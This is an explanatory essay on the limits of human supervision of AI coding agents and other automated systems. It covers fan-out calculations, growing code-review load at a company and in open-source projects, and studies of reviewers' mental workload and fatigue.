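If a share *f* of the original time doesn't shrink and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*). It cannot exceed 1 ÷ *f*. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

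Running more agents doesn't increase the number of these tasks one person can supervise. Each task still takes three hours of the supervisor's own time, so in a 30-hour week she could supervise ten, whether she has four agents or forty. In the same week, she could finish three by hand.

It is hard to know beforehand how much time planning and review will take when an agent writes the code. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed understood an agent's code less well than their own, which suggests that review may take longer than it used to. If planning and review rose from three hours to five on a task that used to take ten, the task could be done at most twice as fast. Good automatic tests would raise that limit if they let the developer read less of the code.

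### Drone operators

Cummings and Mitchell calculated fan-out from an experiment with twelve people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a military mission and had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. One half-hour session had seven of these events and another had thirteen. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

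Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, where queues should have been short. Most of the waiting came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing.

One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and in the harder session they were not controlling all four effectively. This problem was apparent from the revised formula but not from the original.

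That result gives some support to the revised formula, but the experiment didn't fully test it. Everyone had exactly four drones, so the researchers calculated how many a person could handle without testing larger numbers. Only three people used each version of the software. In earlier simulations, one operator could control anywhere from 1 to 12 drones, depending on how much the drones did by themselves. Because that range is so wide, a fan-out figure from one kind of machine is of little use for another.

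### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Remote staff help driverless cars when, for example, something blocks the road. In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other operators described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Most said that their staff give advice but never drive, and that the car can reject the advice. Tesla's staff can also drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, and while doing so they presumably can't supervise any other car.

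The most useful staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice Not Control* (2026). About 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. That ratio overstates the load because some vehicles are always parked, charging or under repair. Waymo also reports that its fleet drives over four million miles a week. If the cars average 15 miles an hour on the road, which is only a guess, about 23 per assistant are on the road at any moment.

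Calculating staff time per ride avoids the problem of parked cars. Each week, with 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours and the cars provide over 400,000 rides. That is less than 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including time assistants spend waiting for requests, so the average ride needs very little help.

These figures can't confirm the fan-out formula, because nobody outside the companies knows the neglect time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles, so 43 is an estimate from two published totals, not a staffing rule.

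One person can serve more cars than drones partly because a car sends a request when it needs help. In the drone experiment, most of the waiting happened because people were slow to notice that a drone was in trouble. Waymo says that the exchange typically lasts only seconds and that the car usually resolves the problem itself before the assistant answers. Waiting is also fairly safe. Aurora's trucks, for example, pull off the road if nobody responds.

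Waymo's assistants work as a pool, so any free person with the right certification can take the next request. Pooling shortens waits considerably. If two of the reviewers from the earlier example share a queue that receives ten items an hour, the average time to a completed review is about 33 minutes. If each has a separate queue that receives five items an hour, the average is 60 minutes. But pooling works only if either reviewer can pick up an item without learning its history, which is much easier for a question about whether a lane is blocked than for a change to a payment system.

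Some operators also limit the load directly. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or takes robotaxis out of service. The equivalent for AI agents would be to hold off on new tasks when the review queue gets too long.

A quick answer may also be wrong. According to the senator's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Interaction time measures only how long a person spends on a machine, so a supervisor can raise her fan-out by checking less carefully.

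### Where AI agents break the assumptions

People who supervise coding agents usually run far fewer than 43. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at their own research organisation. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one described handing 20 small, separate jobs to agents in the cloud.

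Ordinary users run fewer still. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that during one week in June 2026 on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 67.4% of users with organisational accounts and 63.9% of those with individual accounts never had two agents working at the same time. Most of the rest never ran more than two at once. Many users probably had only one task to do, so these figures don't show that they had reached their limit.

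The fan-out formula assumes that the machines are alike and independent. A supervisor can still use it for agents with different tasks by adding up the attention each one needs, but dependence is harder to deal with. Most of the people Long and colleagues interviewed divided the work so that agents wouldn't edit the same files. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Supervisors also take longer to re-orient themselves when they switch between unlike tasks. Another interviewee returned to a session and couldn't remember what they had asked the agent to do.

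Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the fan-out formula ignores false alarms, where an operator attends to a machine that didn't need it. Olsen and Goodrich note a similar effect when a user doesn't trust a robot. The user steps in sooner, which shortens the neglect time even if the robot is doing well.

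AI agents more often cause the opposite problem, because they can look productive long after they have gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that heads quickly towards its target and into a dead end. If a coding agent misunderstands its task after 3 minutes and carries on for another 17, its useful neglect time is 3 minutes, not 20. If each cycle needs 5 minutes of the supervisor's attention, fan-out would be 1.6 instead of 5.

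Some errors are found only weeks after the review. If one result in ten later needs an hour of repair, repairs add an average of 6 minutes to the interaction time for each result. Interaction time then rises from 5 minutes to 11, and fan-out falls from 5 to 2.8. A supervisor who times only her reviews would miss the repair time and believe she could run five agents.

The most important assumption is probably that interaction time stays the same when an agent works for longer. This holds for a robot that drives twice as far before it meets a tree, because it needs no more help when it gets there, but a coding agent that works for twice as long usually produces more to read. If the run grows from 20 minutes to 40 and the review from 5 minutes to 10, fan-out is still five. Longer unattended runs let one person supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than run time.

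Supervising even two agents would be difficult for someone who read everything they wrote. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At the most favourable of these rates, 20 minutes of continuous writing takes 70 minutes to read, which gives a fan-out of about 1.3. Agents also spend time searching and running tests, so the real gap between writing and reading time is smaller. The records of what an agent did are also difficult to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes them as dense, long and quickly generated, and argues that people often can't keep up with the demands of oversight. People who run four agents at once therefore probably rely on tests, summaries and selective reading, as Dhanorkar's interviewees did.

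Better software can reduce some of the waiting. Like the drone operators, the developers Long and colleagues interviewed often found an agent stuck on a question they hadn't noticed. The researchers built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a record of each session and shows which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who did similar short coding tasks with and without it.

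With the tool, developers completed 63% more tasks in the same time and supervised about one more agent at peak. They also said keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The tool seems to have reduced the time developers spent waiting and reorienting themselves without making the agents' work much easier to judge. Because the tasks were short, the test doesn't show whether developers could supervise the extra agent for a whole working day.

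## How review load grows when agents produce more

Review load is the amount of agent output that reaches one reviewer in a given period. A supervisor who runs several agents decides how many to start, but the review load of the colleagues who review her pull requests depends on how much everyone else produces.

If ten developers each propose two changes a week and five people review them, each reviewer gets four changes a week. If agents double the developers' output and the number of reviewers stays the same, each gets eight. If the changes also become 50% longer, each reviewer has three times as much to read as before. Reviewers then have to spend more hours, read less carefully, hand the job to software or let the queue grow.

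### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers, asking them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. The company paid for the coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

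The developers who adopted AI early were already much more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have credited AI with a difference that existed before. The researchers instead measured how each developer's monthly output changed after the developer first used AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Suppose a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22. The researchers would then attribute about four of the six extra pull requests to AI. The comparison included 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who, according to the tools' logs, never did.

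The company reached its target in the tenth month. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and most of the remaining gain came gradually as people used the tools more. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
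| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. These figures imply that the number of active authors also grew by about half. The number of reviewers therefore grew about as fast as the number of authors, but did not keep up with the increase in each author's output.

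Each reviewer reviewed more pull requests after the change, even though the table shows that a smaller percentage were reviewed. Suppose ten reviewers received 100 pull requests before the change. At the rates in the table, they would have commented on 39, silently approved 50 and left 11 unreviewed. After the change, fifteen reviewers would receive 310, comment on about 65, silently approve about 146 and leave about 99 unreviewed. Each reviewer would comment on about four pull requests in both cases, but silently approve nearly ten instead of five. In the company's records, the median reviewer likewise commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

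The amount of considered feedback one person gave seems to have had a limit, and most of the extra work was approved quickly or handled by software. Some approvals without comments may have followed a careful reading, since a reviewer may have nothing to add to a good change. But reviewers are unlikely to have had twice as much time for careful reading.

Counting pull requests also understates the growth in load. Average lines changed per developer rose about 2.4-fold, from 5,246 to 12,505 a month. Since the numbers of reviewers and authors grew in about the same proportion, lines per reviewer must also have risen about 2.4-fold.

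Careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the surge, but fewer changes went through it. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written human comments took at least 63 hours from the first saved work to the merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all changes, the equivalent figure peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. This pattern is what one would expect when reviewers have little spare time.

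AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to merge, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers think this reflects more engaged reviewers rather than more rework. It may also mean the code was harder to understand, which would fit what Dhanorkar's interviewees said.

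### What a flat revert rate leaves out

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and a developer's share did not rise when she adopted AI. One would expect the share to rise if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8 on the same estimate.

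This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about slower damage. A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides that removing the change is easier than repairing it. If a team discovered that its new delete button was erasing past orders, it might well restore the orders and add a small correction. That correction would count as a bug fix, so the revert rate would stay the same.

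Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind of change the researchers could identify. They could not tell whether developers were finally clearing old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They therefore seem to have been busier in general, not with repairs in particular. This comparison misses faults that a colleague fixed or that surfaced more than two weeks later.

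The revert rate also leaves out service failures, security weaknesses and code that works but is hard to change. It can fall because developers make more safe changes, even if just as much goes wrong. If two of 100 changes are reverted, the rate is 2%, but another 100 changes that cause no trouble bring it down to 1%. The rate doesn't measure what reviewers no longer learn about code they haven't read.

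### How far AI explains the change

The evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for how much it did. Developers weren't randomly assigned the tools but chose when to start and how heavily to use them. If many of them started just as they took on a busy project, the estimated effect of AI would include the extra work from that project. Their output was flat in the months before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

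The average effect of adoption ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the results from the two strictest methods are not significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026, well below the raw doubling. About a third of the developers they counted as non-users had submitted at least one change labelled as AI-authored, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

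The review figures are weaker evidence of causation because they come from one company over time, with no comparison group. The company chose to use review software and, towards the end, to approve some changes automatically, so those changes would have gone without human review even if the reviewers had had time for them. The doubled load very probably influenced that decision, but the records can't show what would have happened without it.

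The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, so the researchers treat its productivity gain as an upper bound. A company with a smaller gain would have less extra code to review.

### What reviewers say has changed

Company records show who approved a change but not what the reviewer was looking for. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, choosing most of them for their heavy review load. They then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on code.

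The survey received 2,590 usable responses from the 28,130 people emailed in July and August 2026, a response rate of 9%. People who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer, while the busiest reviewers may not have had time, so it is hard to know which way the sample is biased. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and most questions that asked for a comparison with the time before AI-assisted coding received about 240 to 320 answers each.

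| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted towards concerns such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with the volume and pace is harder | 56% | 22% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
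| The author cannot explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewing leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |

Some interviewees said that AI now removed small faults before they saw the code, so they could think about whether the change was a good idea. Others had stopped reading in detail because there was too much to read, and one said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Both groups would agree with the survey statement that review has shifted towards design and intent, so the 71% agreement doesn't show that review has become deeper.

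Design and detail are also hard to separate. A reviewer who focuses on intent would ask whether managers should be able to delete customers at all. She might never read the few lines of code that also delete the customers' orders, although the accounts department would care more about those lines than about the delete button.

Newman and colleagues measured AI use in review in four ways, including whether people had used AI to review and how often they saw AI-written comments. None of these measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to look for help.

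Yet 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. These answers can all be true, because faster reviews can still take more time in total if there are more of them. If AI cut each review from 30 minutes to 24 but the number of reviews rose from ten to twenty, the total time would rise from five hours to eight. A benefit is also hard to find by comparing users with non-users, because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review and 82% had used it themselves.

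The burden may be heavier for people who review a lot. Interviewees complained that code authors passed review comments straight to an agent and that the same mistakes kept coming back. But more survey respondents reported a decrease in ignored comments and repeated mistakes than an increase. The interviewees were senior developers, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly, so they probably saw more of the worst cases than the average respondent.

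### When software does the first review

GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, introduced an AI reviewer called Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. It comments on pull requests, but the project's maintainers still decide whether to accept the changes. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, followed 689 maintainers who began using it and 1,902 who didn't, mainly in Python projects.

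Once an AI reviewer was in place, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than the comparison group, with about 14% more comments on each. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors submit more when they can expect instant feedback. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month, soon returned to their earlier level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. The AI reviewer seems to have changed both how much work arrived and how people handled it.

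Copilot's reviews had a mixed effect on how quickly pull requests were merged. At any given moment, a human contributor's pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while one from an automated account was about 21% less likely. The advantage also shrank for longer changes, which give maintainers more to read.

Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, such as updating a library when a new version appears. AI agents' accounts made only 1.7% of the pull requests, so the study is better evidence about AI reviewers than about agents' code. Maintainers also chose whether to use the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more submissions. In that case, part of the increase would have happened anyway.

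Reviewers also report an increase in volume. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. They found that 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% reported a moderate or significant increase. The researchers recruited partly from projects where agents had already submitted changes, so the share reporting an increase is probably lower among all reviewers.

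Many of these reviewers had become stricter about which changes they would review. Two thirds wanted an AI-authored change to pass its tests before they would look at it, and 57% wanted a clear description. Vague descriptions were the most common reason for putting off a review. Only 13% said they just reviewed AI-authored changes last. Requiring tests and descriptions returns some of the work to the author, who has to test and explain the change before anyone reviews it.

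Rahman and colleagues found that passing tests were often not enough for people to accept refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. If the tests passed, 52% of respondents said they would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 20% said the same of an AI's. The gap may be exaggerated, because everyone answered the question about people first and the question about AI mentioned human explanation. Still, the result suggests that the same number of pull requests can take more work to review when AI writes them.

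### Why coverage fell at a company and rose in open source

Human review became less common at the company He and colleagues studied, but more common for agents' changes in public projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the rate for human-written changes.

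The starting points explain some of this. Humans already reviewed 89% of the company's changes before the volume tripled, so that share had little room to rise. The open-source figure began very low. Agarwal and colleagues describe how projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, then came to review it much as they review people's work.

The share of agents' changes that get reviewed may also rise because agents spread to different projects. Suppose reviewers look at 40% of agents' changes in small personal projects and 90% in established ones. If 80 of every 100 agent-written changes come from personal projects, reviewers see half of all changes. If only 10 do, reviewers see 85%, even though the review rate for each type of project is the same.

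Some evidence suggests that the kind of project matters this much. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no review from a person or a machine. In projects where they could compare both kinds of author, the unreviewed share was 29% for agents and 35% for people. In the remaining projects, it was about 74% for agents.

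Open-source maintainers can also protect their time in ways that employees often can't. A volunteer may leave a stranger's pull request unanswered for months, and a count of merged changes won't include it. A colleague's change usually needs an answer, so if nobody has time to review it, the company has to wait, approve it quickly or let software approve it.

Researchers also disagree about who counts as a reviewer. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault, the agent opens a pull request from its own account, and she reads and merges it. She could count as a human reviewer, or as an author who approved her own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agents' changes appear to get more or less independent review than people's. In their data, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while the comparable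 figure for human changes was 21.5%.

The same problem probably explains a result in *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026). Among merged changes that people submitted from their own accounts with AI help, 79% had no comment or review from anybody else. When an automated account submitted the change, the share was under 2%. A developer who submits an agent's work herself is counted as its author, but if the agent submits it, her comments are counted as somebody else's. This seems more likely than maintainers being so much more careful with changes from automated accounts.

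| Study | Changes counted | Share without human review |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | All changes at one company | Rose from 11% to 32% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, agent-written | Fell from over 50% towards 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, human-written | Steady at about 14% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agent-written, in projects with both kinds | About 70% |
| Duma and colleagues | Human-written, in the same projects | About 69% |
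| Gao and colleagues | Merged, submitted by people with AI help | 79% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, human-written | 19.8% |

In the rows for human-written changes, the share of ordinary open-source changes with no human review ranges from 14% to 69%, depending on the study. Differences that large must come mostly from which projects the researchers sampled and what they counted, so it makes little sense to compare percentages from different studies. A trend or contrast within a single study is more informative, though the example of the spreading agents shows that a trend can mislead too.

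Duma and colleagues found almost no difference between agents' and people's changes in how often any human took part in the review, but the comments differed. In projects with both kinds of author, about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. A count of human comments can therefore include many that direct a tool and involve little judgement of the code.

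*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and receiving fewer human review comments per line. That rate would fall even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before, which the median reviewer at He's company roughly did.

The company's experience is probably the better guide for an organisation adopting agents, because its developers worked in an established review system and their output grew faster than the number of people available to check it. The rise in open-source coverage looks more like early experimental projects adopting normal practice.

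### The time authors spend checking

Developers also check AI output before a colleague sees it. METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how long whole tasks took, including this checking. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

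METR used screen recordings to measure how developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and being idle. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Supervising the AI added more time than the developers saved on typing and searching.

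The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and shouldn't be taken as a measure of current agents. In a later round of the experiment, which METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial appeared to be about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, although both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because many developers kept out of the experiment tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Excluding those tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was.

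The original result does fit one pattern at He's company. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The developers in METR's trial also worked on mature code, where an AI tool is more likely to miss unwritten conventions that the person checking its work knows.

### Scientific papers and patient messages

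Academic peer review has a similar imbalance between writing and checking. Xu and colleagues give the example of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose 2026 conference drew over 23,000 papers. AI reviewed them within a day, which human experts could not have done. But Xu and colleagues also cite research in which AI reviewers agreed with one another more than human reviewers did and gave better scores to papers after superficial AI rewriting. A second AI review may therefore add less than a second human review would.

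Review load can also grow when the number of items stays the same. In 2023, doctors at the University of California San Diego's health system began receiving AI drafts of replies to patients' messages, which they could edit, send or ignore. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 doctors who had the drafts with 70 who didn't. The drafts were associated with about 22% more time spent reading and replies that were about 18% longer, but no clear change in the time spent replying. Doctors with drafts had to check them as well as read the patients' messages. Drafts from newer models may need less correction, but longer drafts still take more time to read.

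## Mental effort and fatigue

How tiring review is depends on its mental workload, not only on how long it takes. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task demands. Deciding whether a 40-minute connection is long enough demands more than copying names into a booking form. When an agent takes over the copying, its supervisor may spend most of the day making decisions.

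Whether an agent makes a developer's day easier depends on what she does with the time it saves. Suppose each of her tasks involves 60 minutes of routine typing, which takes 30% of her attention, and 30 minutes of hard decisions, which take 90%. Her average workload is 50%. If an agent does all the typing, each task takes her 30 minutes and 40% less effort. But if she starts a new task as soon as she finishes one, her average workload rises to 90%. In a six-hour day, she then finishes twelve tasks instead of four and puts in 80% more effort.

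### Quiet and busy phases

In *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft* (1989), the aviation researcher Earl Wiener reported on pilots of the Boeing 757, whose computers could fly most of a route. Automation reduced their work in quiet phases such as cruising, when they had little to do anyway, and added work in busy ones, a pattern Wiener called "clumsy automation". If a controller changed the runway shortly before landing, for example, the crew had to reprogram the flight computer while watching for other aircraft.

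Coding agents may have a similar effect. They save a lot of typing when the developer already knows what to write. But if a repair fails just before a release, she has to work through code she didn't write. Her average workload over the week could fall while her worst hour gets harder, though she has more freedom than a pilot to put off a difficult decision.

Quiet phases aren't always restful. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviewed evidence that watching for rare signals takes mental effort. Many researchers had thought it was easy, and that people missed signals because they were understimulated. In the studies reviewed, people rated these monitoring tasks as highly demanding, and felt more distressed and less engaged afterward. Blood also flowed more slowly through the brain's arteries as performance declined. Warm and colleagues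 concluded that sustained monitoring uses up mental resources, which would help explain why people detect fewer signals over time.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks with simple displays. It applies best to someone who must watch an agent continuously, for instance while the agent works on a live customer database. It applies less well to the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who rarely watched their agents and put their effort into reviewing the results.

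### How researchers measure workload

Researchers can ask people how hard a task was, test how much attention they have left over, or record physical signs of effort.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | After a task, the person rates its mental, physical and time demands, and her own effort, performance and frustration | Effort she didn't notice or has forgotten, and short peaks within the task |
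| Performance on a second task | She also responds to a simple signal while she works, and slower responses suggest that the main task is taking more of her attention | Whether the extra attention goes into useful thinking or into operating the tool |
| Physiological signs | Sensors record brain activity, heart rate, blinks or pupil size | Why a sign changed, since stress, movement or light can also affect it |

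Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six workload ratings, at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It is inexpensive and needs no equipment, but a pilot who filled it in once at the end of a flight would give a single set of ratings for both a dull cruise and a hectic landing. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), the six ratings also often rise and fall together, so they contain less information than six independent measurements would.

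The ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring performance. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) compared programmers' ratings with their performance, with and without AI. High effort ratings were associated with worse performance, but ratings of mental demand showed no clear relationship with it.

Second-task tests can detect effort that people don't report, but few developers would tolerate responding to a buzzer all day. *RTMS* (2026), which describes a system that helps students find faults in programs, calls such tests precise but impractical for programming. It considers self-reports too biased and too slow for giving help during a task, and favours eye tracking.

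### When the measures disagree

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students six short Java programs to read. For half the programs, the students could consult Google's Gemini chatbot while reading, but not during the quiz that followed. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button on their thumb as soon as they felt it.

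Participants responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. The gap was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. Yet their ratings of their own workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly, and their average quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

White and colleagues think the students had to manage the chatbot as well as understand the program, and didn't notice the extra effort. This is plausible, especially as the researchers excluded moments when typing might have delayed the students' button presses. They also suggest that the slower responses during the quiz came from a weaker understanding of the code. This is more doubtful because the students with AI did just as well on the quiz, although the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

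The paper's title also overstates the evidence that the students failed to notice the effort. The researchers analysed 8,048 reaction times, but each student filled in the NASA-TLX only six times, so a small difference in the ratings would have been much harder to detect than one in the reaction times. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, so they may have been judging the part without AI as much as the part with it.

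*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring supervision. Eleven students each worked for 20 minutes with a chat assistant and 20 minutes with a coding agent, while an electroencephalography (EEG) headset recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. Each student used one tool on their own project and the other on unfamiliar code.

The researchers measured load by dividing the strength of one type of brain wave at the front of the head by the strength of another type further back. This ratio tends to rise when people hold more in mind. They then divided it by the same student's ratio at rest and took the natural logarithm, so zero means no change from rest.

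| Median load | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Unfamiliar code | 0.25 | 0.49 |

A value of 0.67 means that the ratio was about twice its resting level, and 0.94 means about 2.6 times. The gap between the tools was largest when students were writing instructions and when they were checking the running program, and smaller when they were reading code or the AI's output. If this pattern is real, the extra effort comes when a supervisor has to work out what she wants and whether she got it.

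No student used both tools on the same project. Those who used the agent on unfamiliar code had a lower median load with it than with the chat assistant on their own project, 0.49 compared with 0.67. Averaged over both groups, load was still higher with the agent, but the choice of project made more difference than the choice of tool. Only three students provided usable EEG data for the agent on their own project, and the researchers did not test the differences in load statistically. The results justify a larger study but don't settle whether agents increase workload.

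A second EEG measure, which compares activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, suggested that students were less engaged in the work when they used the agent, even on their own projects. Schutz and colleagues argue that people lose interest when they no longer make the choices behind a result. Supervision could then be tiring and unengaging at the same time, as it was for the plant operators whose work Bainbridge called both boring and responsible.

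Some of the workload may come from poor tools. In *AgentStepper* (2026), people looking for faults in coding agents reported lower workload on all three tasks when they had an interactive debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The largest differences were in how successful and how frustrated they felt. The participants were repairing the agents rather than reviewing their output, but supervisors also have to work out why an agent did what it did.

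### The "AI brain fry" survey

Experiments that last an hour or two can't show whether months of this work exhaust people. The best-known survey on that question comes from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Julie Bedard and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes the survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies and defines AI brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity.

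Axios reported in *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry at some point. The researchers found that workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. According to ITPro, a technology news site, some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches. The share who reported brain fry was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% in management. Such differences can be unreliable when the groups are small. If 75 people in the survey worked in marketing, for example, the margin of error for that group would be about ten percentage points either way.

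Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Burnout was about 15% lower among people for whom AI took over routine tasks. These results are compatible because burnout is a longer-lasting exhaustion with work. Someone who no longer has to fill in expense forms may feel better about her job and still find an afternoon of checking AI output very tiring.

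The survey asked people about their work and fatigue only once, so it can estimate how common a complaint is and which complaints go together, but not what caused them. Oversight may well tire people, but there are other possible explanations. Ambitious people in demanding jobs may take on more agents and be more tired anyway, or tired people may find the same amount of checking more burdensome. Someone having a bad week might also give gloomier answers to every question. The lower burnout may have another explanation too, since well-run teams may be better at both automating dull work and looking after their staff.

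Another problem is that the definition of brain fry names AI as the cause, so workers had to judge for themselves whether AI had tired them out. Without an equivalent question about meetings or email, it is hard to know whether 14% is a lot. The figure also combines people who felt this way once with people who feel it every day.

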